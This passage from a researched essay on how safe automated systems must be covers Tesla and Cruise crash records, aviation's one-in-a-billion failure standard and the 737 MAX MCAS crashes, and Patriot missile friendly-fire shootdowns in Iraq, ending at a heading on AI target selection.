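The jury found Tesla 33% at fault and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. In July, three state attorneys general asked an appeals court to overturn it or reduce the punitive damages, arguing that excessive awards discourage useful innovation, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

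More recent crashes look different from the ones that prompted the Autopilot investigation. In 2025 NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving after finding six crashes in which a Tesla had run a red light. NHTSA later told Tesla that it had 62 complaints and 14 company crash reports that might involve the same kinds of traffic violation.

Tesla blacks out the crash descriptions in the reports it must file, so journalists have been matching the remaining details to local news. By 15 October 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* had identified nine fatal crashes this way. Four cars had left the road, three had crashed at intersections, and two had stopped in a live traffic lane and were hit from behind. On 18 November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) reported in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that an ongoing investigation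 had found three more. Electrek is openly hostile to Tesla's secrecy, but others can check the times, places and vehicles it used to match the crashes.

### Why the counts give no crash rate

These numbers can't be converted into error rates because nobody has supplied how far the cars drove. Companies that report crashes to the federal government don't have to say how many cars they have or how far those cars drive, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. IIHS, the insurance institute whose researchers studied Waymo, has asked NHTSA to require standardised mileage reports.

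The missing mileage data could reverse the conclusion. Electrek estimates that Tesla accounts for about 85% of reported driver-assistance crashes, but it believes that Teslas also drive the most miles under driver assistance. If they drove 95% of those miles, Tesla's reported crash rate would be about 70% lower than that of the other manufacturers combined. If they drove half, Tesla's rate would be nearly six times that of the others.

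The crash counts are unreliable too. A Tesla usually reports a crash to the company automatically only if it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes that police record. Many other manufacturers learn of a crash only when a customer complains, so they may miss even more. Tesla's published crash rates typically count only crashes that set off an airbag or similar device, so comparing them with a human rate for all police-reported crashes would make Teslas seem much safer than they are.

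Even an accurate count of crashes with the system engaged would include some that the system didn't cause. Companies must report any sufficiently serious crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that in one fatal crash in Texas, the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

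*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former NHTSA safety adviser, linked automotive AI in the United States to at least 25 deaths. That total includes both driver-assistance and driverless cars, which makes it harder to interpret because the two fail in different ways. Suppose driver-assistance software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and drivers catch 99 out of 100. The car will crash once every million miles. Without the driver, the same car would crash every 10,000 miles. A driver-assistance record therefore measures the driver and the software together, and can't show what would happen if the driver stopped watching.

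### What regulators tolerated

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, operated cars with nobody behind the wheel. According to IEEE Spectrum, one of them hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023 because its software estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and rejected correct laser measurements.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but ran her over before stopping. It then began to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

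Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. The department said Cruise had at first shown it only the part of the video before the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business that December.

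Uber suspended testing after Herzberg's death, resumed it in Pittsburgh nine months later and sold its self-driving division in December 2020. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the car's safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

Tesla never stopped selling driver assistance. It retired the Autopilot name after the Miami verdict, but the Netherlands approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026 (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

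If the response to each company had depended only on the number of deaths, Cruise would have faced the mildest response and Tesla the harshest. Teslas drive far more miles than Cruise's taxis did, which may justify some of the difference in how the companies were treated, but regulators didn't have comparable crash rates for the two.

Concealment better explains why Cruise lost its permits. Cruise might well have kept them if it had been frank about its car dragging a pedestrian, although the dragging was also a serious safety failure. Tesla is secretive too, and that hasn't stopped its sales. One difference is that Tesla withholds crash descriptions from the public, which NHTSA's confidentiality rules allow, whereas Cruise misled regulators.

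The best explanation is probably who was supposed to be driving. Cruise needed a permit to run cars without a driver, so California could stop it with one order. A Tesla using driver assistance legally has a human driver and needs no such permit, and NHTSA must establish a safety defect to force a recall. Three companies are too few to separate these explanations reliably. The Miami verdict also suggests that having a human driver no longer fully protects the manufacturer from liability.

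An experiment supports the idea that having a human driver reduces the blame placed on the machine. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) described hypothetical crashes in which a car under shared human and machine control killed a pedestrian. When only one of the two made an error, participants mostly blamed that one. When both did, participants blamed the machine less. This is a problem for nuclear command, where giving a human the final say might make people more tolerant of the software's errors without making those errors rarer.

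### How safe people want the cars to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, asked 499 people whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk. Some considered self-driving cars and others human-driven ones. For the same share of people to tolerate them, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents wanted the risk to be about a hundredth of the current level.

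Four to five times as safe means 75% to 80% less harm. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would just pass that test, but the hundredfold standard would require a 99% reduction.

In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) used three preregistered studies with 4,566 participants to look for the reasons behind such demands. They identified two biases. People tend to distrust algorithms even when the algorithms perform better, and most drivers think they are better than average. Drivers who think they are much safer than average can therefore see a car as less safe than themselves, even when it is safer than the average driver. The researchers found these biases very hard to change.

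Answers to hypothetical questions may not predict behaviour well, though. Many people now pay to ride in driverless taxis, and probably few of them checked the crash statistics first.

Demanding near-perfection can also lead to more deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, compared allowing automated cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. Over about 30 years, allowing them earlier saved more lives in every scenario modelled, and in many it saved over half a million more. Human drivers keep killing people during the wait, and the cars continue to improve after they are introduced. If cars that were 10% safer had done half of America's driving in 2024, about 2,000 fewer people would have died.

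This argument is much weaker for nuclear command, because human control of nuclear weapons doesn't kill tens of thousands of people every year. Delaying a useful safeguard there could still be a terrible mistake, but nobody can use an annual death toll to estimate the harm.

Kalra and Groves's policy is hard to apply even on the road, because regulators must know when self-driving cars have become 10% safer than human drivers. Demonstrating a 10% improvement in the death rate would take roughly 50 billion miles of driving, by the same method that gave 11 billion miles for a 20% improvement. A regulator following the policy would have to rely on injury data, simulations and engineering tests instead, and might approve a car that was worse than human drivers.

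## The one-in-a-billion standard for airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have lived with a similar problem for decades. They must approve an airliner before it carries passengers, when it has no crash record worth counting. So they set a numerical limit, which looks far stricter than anything regulators ask of cars. A failure that would bring down a transport aircraft must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour. (The limit for American warheads is also one in a billion, but per weapon lifetime.)

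The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the limit in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), advisory circular 25.1309-1B, which explains how manufacturers can show that an aircraft's systems are safe. The limit applies to each *failure condition*, a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all flight controls, whatever combination of faults causes it. Failure conditions with worse effects must be rarer.

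| Class of failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | An overloaded crew, or a few serious or fatal injuries | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

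Because the standard is "on the order of" one in a billion, a calculated three in a billion can still pass. A second rule is at least as important. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

### Where the number comes from

British regulators worked out the figure for Concorde in the 1960s. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that aircraft systems caused 10% of them. Catastrophic system failures of all kinds should therefore happen less than once in ten million hours. Adding up every possible failure to check this proved impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

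10⁻⁶ × 10% ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The 100 was a convenient assumption rather than a count. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would carry three times the intended risk. The FAA, which adopted the British approach in 1982, doesn't treat one in a billion as a target for accident rates. It also warns that a calculated probability below that is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen.

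Across a whole fleet, the limit is less strict than it sounds. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) estimate that if 1,000 aircraft fly for 30 years, a single failure condition at the limit has about a 10% chance of occurring at least once. If each aircraft had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, there would be about ten catastrophes on average over the same period.

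At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles and an assumed average speed of 30 mph, American roads have 36 deaths per 100 million hours of driving, or about 4 per 10 million hours. That is about 360 times the airliner limit, but the ratio is misleading because the road figure counts deaths from every cause, including drunk driving, while the airliner figure covers a single failure condition in one aircraft.

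The British starting point of one severe accident per million flight hours is more comparable to the road figure because it includes all causes, and it is nearly three times as high. The comparison is still imperfect, since one air accident can kill hundreds of people, and an airliner at 500 mph covers about 17 times as much ground in an hour as a car at 30 mph. Airliners have also become much safer since the 1960s. But anyone who says that aviation tolerates hundreds of times less risk than driving is probably comparing the limit for a single type of aircraft failure with the road rate for all causes.

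### Why testing cannot demonstrate it

By the 3/*n* rule used for Waymo's miles, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a slightly stricter requirement, at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would fail on average once in ten billion hours. Testers could expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

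Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program should believe after it has run for *t₀* hours without failing. On their assumptions, the probability that it survives another *t* hours is *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *t₀*, so after a thousand hours without failure, the observer should give the program only an even chance of surviving the next thousand. To give it an even chance of surviving a billion hours, the observer must first see it run for a billion without failing. Anyone who claims such reliability after less testing must already have believed most of it for other reasons.

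Fixing faults as they appear doesn't solve this problem, because the frequent ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. Butler and Finelli examined an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If it kept improving at that rate, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required reliability, and waiting for the last to appear would take about 340,000 years. A repair can also introduce a new fault, as Waymo's school-bus release did.

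Redundancy looks more promising. Suppose three separately written programs vote on every command, and each is wrong once in a million times. If their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong on the same command only about three times in a trillion. Engineers can test for one error in a million, so they could apparently prove that the whole system is extremely reliable by testing each program and multiplying the error rates.

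Separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson that Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program each processed a million test cases, and errors coincided far more often than they would have if the versions failed independently. Part of the reason is that some inputs are harder to handle, so programmers working separately are likely to make mistakes on the same ones. Such failures have a common cause even though the programs share no parts, and they are hard to rule out by testing. If two programs failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, although that rate is 100 times too high.

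Computing has become far cheaper since 1993, and simulators can now run enormous numbers of tests. Littlewood and Strigini accepted in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that this had weakened the purely statistical obstacle. But it leaves doubt about whether the simulator is realistic and whether each result is judged correctly. A billion simulated hours are little help if the simulator leaves out the situation that causes the crash.

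### What regulators accept instead

Manufacturers therefore build a case from several kinds of evidence. They start with redundant hardware, whose independence is easier to defend because engineers can separate the parts and give them different power supplies. Then they analyse which combinations of failures would be catastrophic. Suppose a backup pump can break without anyone noticing. If regular checks keep the chance that it is already broken to one in 1,000, and the main pump fails once in a million hours, the aircraft will lose both about once in a billion hours. A single cause that disabled both pumps would invalidate that calculation, so the FAA also expects manufacturers to look for shared causes, such as a fire, a leak, a maintenance error or a sensor that feeds several systems.

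For complex software, the FAA accepts that exhaustive testing may be impossible and relies on controlling how the software is developed. Engineers write down what the software must do, check that these requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. The more severe the possible failure, the more rigorous this work has to be. But the process doesn't produce a failure rate, so a company can follow every step and still not know whether its program will fail once in a million hours or once in a billion.

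In Littlewood and Strigini's unkind summary of this position, regulators demand a tiny probability of failure, find that nobody can prove it, and accept "some other, insufficient method of certification". Some readers called that a caricature. Other specialists think it is a mistake to attach probabilities to design errors at all, because the numbers encourage self-delusion. That worry seems fair, but the risk to passengers would be just as uncertain without the numbers.

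Using a good development method is some evidence that software will meet the standard, but less than one might hope. In their 1993 paper, the pair calculated that if a method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of another success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that is 92%, which leaves an 8% chance that the next aircraft's software falls short, a risk most people would not call "extremely improbable".

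Service history helps to fill the gap, but only after passengers have begun to fly. *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight* (Strigini, 2025) gives a hypothetical example. Suppose 90% of newly certified models have an accident rate of at most one in ten million flights, as their makers claim, while the other 10% crash once in 100 flights. Passengers who don't know which kind of model they are on face a risk of up to about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the analysis was wrong.

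Making the claimed number smaller would hardly change that result. A record of safe flights lowers the passenger's bound, because a model that crashes once in 100 flights would soon crash. A backup argument can lower it too. If the maker can show that even a bad model would crash no more than once in 10,000 flights, the bound falls to about one in 100,000.

Airliners are very safe in practice, so the combined methods evidently work better than the proof of any single part would suggest. But much of this safety record comes from gradual changes to familiar designs, so it is weaker evidence about a new kind of system.

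### Software that learns from data

In ordinary aircraft software, an engineer can trace a piece of code to the requirement it serves. A neural network's behaviour comes from many numbers adjusted during training, and engineers cannot trace any one of them to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) therefore treats the training data as part of what a manufacturer must justify. It also warns that machine-learning systems can be sensitive to model updates and changes in operating conditions.

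The other kinds of evidence are weaker too. Two networks trained on similar data may well share blind spots, the same problem that separately written programs have. Service history counts for less after a network is retrained, just as it does after Waymo releases new software.

Learned software could still be acceptable in some roles. The FAA points out that a complicated system can have simple failures. A wind shear predictor may contain very complex software, but the only failures that matter are raising a false alarm, misleading the crew and ceasing to predict. Designers can plan for these without understanding every internal step. EASA would similarly require less of an AI tool if something independent fully checks its output. The difficult cases are those in which nothing else can detect a wrong output in time.

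European rules for these systems were still unfinished in late 2026. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, it planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply them to particular parts of aviation. In June 2026 it published draft guidance for more ambitious uses, including operations with the human remote or absent, and took comments until 12 August. Meanwhile, EASA was already applying its earlier guidance to some projects through special conditions.

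Manufacturers and regulators have been writing a joint technical standard since 2019 through the European body EUROCAE and the US-based SAE International. In slides for an August 2025 FAA meeting, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the standard as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with supporting documents on use cases and reinforcement learning due in mid-2027. The FAA's 2024 AI roadmap distinguishes software that has finished learning before it flies from software that keeps learning in service.

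### How the 737 MAX got through

The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which contributed to two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, was a fairly simple software function that used no machine learning. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. MCAS compensated by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

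MCAS measured the nose's angle to the airflow with one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down for up to about ten seconds. The pilots could reverse the movement with switches on the control column, but if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea about 12 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesian investigators found that a replacement sensor was misaligned by about 21 degrees. Its false readings set off MCAS, which the captain countered more than 20 times before the crash. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people.

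The rules don't allow a single fault to cause a catastrophic failure condition, so they should have excluded this design. They didn't, because Boeing had classified a false activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major". The limit for a major condition is one per 100,000 flight hours, 10,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one, and the ban on single faults doesn't apply.

The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the unwanted movement, trim against it and, if necessary, cut the power to the stabiliser's motor, as they would for other faults that made the stabiliser run away. The House transportation committee found in 2020 that federal guidelines were based on a response within four seconds, but that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator years before the crashes and had judged the result catastrophic.

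A 2019 NTSB review of Boeing's assumptions found that the company had tested how pilots reacted to the stabiliser's movement but had not simulated the sensor failure behind it. On the real flights, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning that shook the captain's control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude. The pilots had to work out the cause from all these symptoms. Before the first crash, most 737 MAX pilots didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals with the FAA's agreement.

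Knowing about MCAS was not enough to save the Ethiopian crew. They cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel. They apparently switched the power back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The MAX had made roughly half a million flights by then. If these averaged two to three hours, the two crashes amount to a rate of between one and two per million flight hours, more than a thousand times the limit for a catastrophic condition. Two crashes are too few to give a precise rate, but even the low end of a 95% confidence interval would be more than a hundred times the limit.

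MCAS may well have met the limit set by Boeing's classification of its failure as "major", which was one in 100,000 flight hours. It is known to have activated falsely on three flights: the two that crashed and the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, when the crew cut power to the stabilizer trim motor in time and landed safely. Three activations in a million or more hours is below that limit. The sensor was about as reliable as it had to be for a failure classified as major, so a more exact calculation of how often it failed would not have shown that the classification was wrong.

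After the first crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to stop the stabiliser and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. That December, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second crash, and the FAA cleared it to return in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading and never moves the stabiliser further than pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

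Congress also told the FAA to make manufacturers document pilots' response times more clearly, and the 2024 circular does so. Under the circular, manufacturers should verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to act on it in time, and should consider what happens if they don't. But the FAA still considers it infeasible to estimate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the analysis may assume the crew responds correctly. Crews regained control in one of the three known MCAS cases.

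## Patriot missiles that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system also depended on people to correct its mistakes. Its software classified whatever the radar detected, and its crew had to notice when it was wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. Another battery locked its radar on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the battery.

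Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for destroying incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. He thinks Safeguard's near-autonomy was reasonable because in a nuclear war "all bets are off" and people will tolerate a great deal of risk. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley therefore accepts more automation for nuclear war than for conventional war, the reverse of the usual ranking, though Safeguard could only intercept missiles, not order a nuclear strike.

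In 2003 Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals.

### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent towards an air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw their screen display the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, coming directly at them. They queried it with IFF ("identification friend or foe"), a radio system that prompts friendly aircraft to identify themselves. They got no reply and fired, instantly killing both men in the Tornado.

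The summary of the British inquiry, the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), describes a chain of failures:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because they covered the many types available worldwide rather than the ones Iraq might have. The descending Tornado met them.
- The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had checked the encrypted mode before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered a single query during the whole mission.
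- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, so they lacked the wider picture that might have shown them a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.
- The Tornado followed the published route home, but whoever planned the route had not allowed for where the Patriots could shoot.

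The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had covered generic threats, with little on Iraq's weapons or how to recognise a false alarm.

The crew also had less confirmation than they seemed to have. The software counted the lack of an IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the symbol on the screen and the unanswered query were partly the same evidence, and one fault in the Tornado had weakened both checks.

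US Central Command concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. It found no negligence and disciplined no one, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

A day later, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot thought the battery was Iraqi and fired an anti-radiation missile, the type of weapon the first crew had mistaken the Tornado for. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. UPI (2003) cites a Washington Post report that the battery's crew had taken cover from artillery and left the system in automatic mode, which would mean nobody was supervising it.

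After the Tornado's loss, a British commander told his crews that the Americans had revised their rules and that there was "no danger of inadvertent engagement". According to Hawley, one change was that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so they could not fire until someone had taken a second look.

On 2 April this safeguard failed. Near Karbala, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, an error investigators later attributed to radar interference. The officer directing the battle at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant only to prepare them, but he didn't know or had forgotten that they were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes the interceptor searched for the missile, found none, and homed in on the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White, who had listed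 Patriots among his main worries in his last email home.

Central Command's summary differs slightly. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), Central Command said that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, but did not explain why the operators had been fooled. It added that two batteries reported the same hostile missile, and that each report made the operators "increasingly confident" in the other.

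The second report probably added very little evidence. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) explains that when Patriot radars worked close together and tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. On that account, the second radar was not an independent check and may have helped create the error it seemed to confirm.

### Four error rates from the same two shootdowns

The Defense Science Board counted nine Iraqi missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine, and the Board judged that it certainly stopped eight and probably stopped the ninth. In the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties within reach of about 60 Patriot batteries. Several error rates can be calculated from these figures.

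| Exposure | Friendly aircraft shot down | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft that Patriot shot down | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Patriot engagements | 2 of 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sorties | 2 of 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of a coalition aircraft by a battery | 2 of about 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The first rate is 100% because no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war, so every aircraft Patriot could have shot down was friendly. The last rate is the least precise because the military has published no count of radar tracks. The 2.5 million is 41,000 sorties multiplied by 60 batteries, which assumes that every sortie passed every battery once. The Board says only that the possible observations were "in the millions".

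Ding and Hawley count the engagements differently. Ding counts three errors in 12 engagements, or 25%, by including the F-16, which Patriot never fired at. Hawley counts two in 11, or 18%. With so few engagements, a 95% confidence interval around Hawley's figure runs from about 2% to 52%.

The most useful error rate depends on who is using it. A pilot needs the risk per sortie. This was about 12 times the 737 MAX's crash rate per flight before regulators grounded the plane, although pilots in a war accept dangers that airline passengers don't. An engineer comparing two versions of the software would want the rate per track. For an officer deciding whether to let a battery fire, the rate per engagement matters most, because it is the chance that the target is friendly once the system is about to shoot.

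That chance depends heavily on the base rate, or how often real threats occur. Friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. If Patriot had shot at one friendly sortie in 1,000, it would have fired at 41 friendly aircraft and nine missiles, and 82% of its engagements would have been mistakes. To keep mistakes to 1% of engagements, it could have shot at only about one friendly sortie in 450,000.

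All four rates leave out near misses. The analyst Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, reported that more than a few allied crews had to drop chaff, swerve and call for help to make a Patriot radar break its lock. Counting those incidents would raise only the last two rates, because the first two cover only shots that Patriot took.

It is hard to find a human error rate to compare with Patriot's. People also fired on their own side in the same war when Patriot wasn't involved. The Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report* lists a British tank that fired on another, killing two soldiers, and an American A-10 that attacked a British vehicle, killing one. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that a Kuwaiti fighter probably shot down three American jets in March 2026. But nobody has reported how many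 times those people could have made such a mistake, and pilots and tank crews don't do the same task as a Patriot battery.

### Why the earlier record was a poor guide

Patriot had been used in combat once before, in the 1991 Gulf War, and its crews had not fired on any allied aircraft. According to UPI, they were then under "weapons hold", the strictest setting, which allows crews to fire only in self-defence or on a specific order. The clean record therefore reflected the restriction as much as the system. Hawley heard of several close calls in 1991, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot and later cut its crews' experience and training.

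Peacetime exercises had given plenty of warning:

- In a 1988 exercise with IFF jammed, Patriot batteries "fired on" half of the friendly jets that strayed into their zones. With IFF working, the figure was 6%.
- A 1993 test in crowded airspace produced levels of simulated friendly fire that the National Research Council called "unacceptably high".
- Operational testing had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding quotes Scharre's observation that the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operators' training.
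- Many training exercises had shown the encrypted IFF mode performing poorly. The Defense Science Board was "puzzled" that nobody had fixed it.

The tests predicted the kind of mistake fairly well but could not predict how often it would happen, partly because the war had a different mix of targets. The Army had designed Patriot's largely automatic procedures for heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq Patriot faced nine missiles in a month and many friendly aircraft. The 6% figure from 1988 applied only to jets that had strayed into a missile zone with their IFF working. Nobody could convert it into a rate per sortie without knowing how often jets would stray and how often IFF would fail.

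Some tests also measured whether an interceptor hit its target, which can't show whether the crew chose the right one. To see the false tracks from radar interference, testers would have needed to fly aircraft among several radars placed close together. Before the war the Army had run just four operational tests of its newest interceptor, the PAC-3. Two of seven missiles destroyed their targets, one struck a glancing blow, and four missed or failed to launch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. Those results made Patriot look worse at hitting missiles than it proved to be in Iraq, where the targets were easier than Scuds and most of the interceptors were older models.

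In one simulation, waiting 60 seconds before firing had reduced friendly fire by 86% without letting any additional hostile aircraft through. Friendly aircraft that strayed from their expected paths did so for 30 to 79 seconds, while hostile ones did so for at least 90. But that result was for aircraft, and the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. Waiting 60 seconds would have used up all the time they thought they had.

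### What changed afterwards

After White's death, the Air Force barred Patriot batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to wait for permission, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Luckily, Iraq launched no more missiles that needed stopping. The friendly-fire rate fell to zero, but only because the military accepted a much greater risk of missed interceptions. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

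Other proposals and changes were less drastic. The British inquiry's reviewer recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Defense Science Board wanted a better IFF, safe corridors for returning aircraft, better links between batteries and other radars, and more control for operators. The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and began teaching crews to question the software's classifications. But it did not lengthen training much, and Hawley reports that crews still made similar errors in later tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

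The Army never withdrew Patriot. The Board criticised its handling of friendly aircraft but called its missile defence "a substantial success" and expected to rely on it well into the future. American forces were still using it in 2026. That year, one of its interceptors probably exploded over a neighbourhood in Bahrain, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Analysis of Patriot Incident in Bahrain*. Reuters (2026) reported that the blast injured dozens of civilians.

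### Whether the crews were a real check

Hawley's experience supports Scharre's view that the crews were only nominally in control. The Pentagon required "positive human control" over such weapons, but Hawley writes that in practice this could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens for hours, and after a long idle shift they have a poor grasp of the situation when an alarm comes. They are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much. Hawley concludes that a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

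The other reading is that the Army trained and equipped its crews badly. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked codes, communications and practice with false alarms, all of which an army can supply. Kahn and colleagues compare Patriot with the Navy's Aegis air defence system and argue that doctrine and training can create or reduce automation bias. Ding puts more of the blame on how the Pentagon bought the software, since operators could comment only when it was too late to change the design. He doubts that even experienced crews could have made up for Patriot's identification problems in the time available.

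In December 2024 the Navy's Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to its carrier. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift had just taken over and didn't know that the ship's IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators quoted by Task & Purpose found that the sailors on watch had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown. The case doesn't settle the matter in favour of training, because although better teamwork could have saved the aircraft, the Navy had trained and certified these sailors to work as a team.

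The F/A-18 case is the harder one for anyone who hopes to make automation safe by adding a human decision. After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders stopped relying on the software alone and required a person to order each launch. That person then launched a missile unintentionally because he misunderstood what his own order would do. A clearer display or a separate command to fire might well have prevented that mistake, but the commanders discovered the need for one only after White had been killed.

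## Target selection with AI in Gaza and Iran

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide. Officers who choose people and buildings for air strikes usually have longer, and they can check a target against other evidence before anyone fires. Israel in 2023 and the United States in 2026 reportedly used AI to pick targets much faster than before. In both wars, the worst reported failures were in checking the targets.

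### Lavender's list

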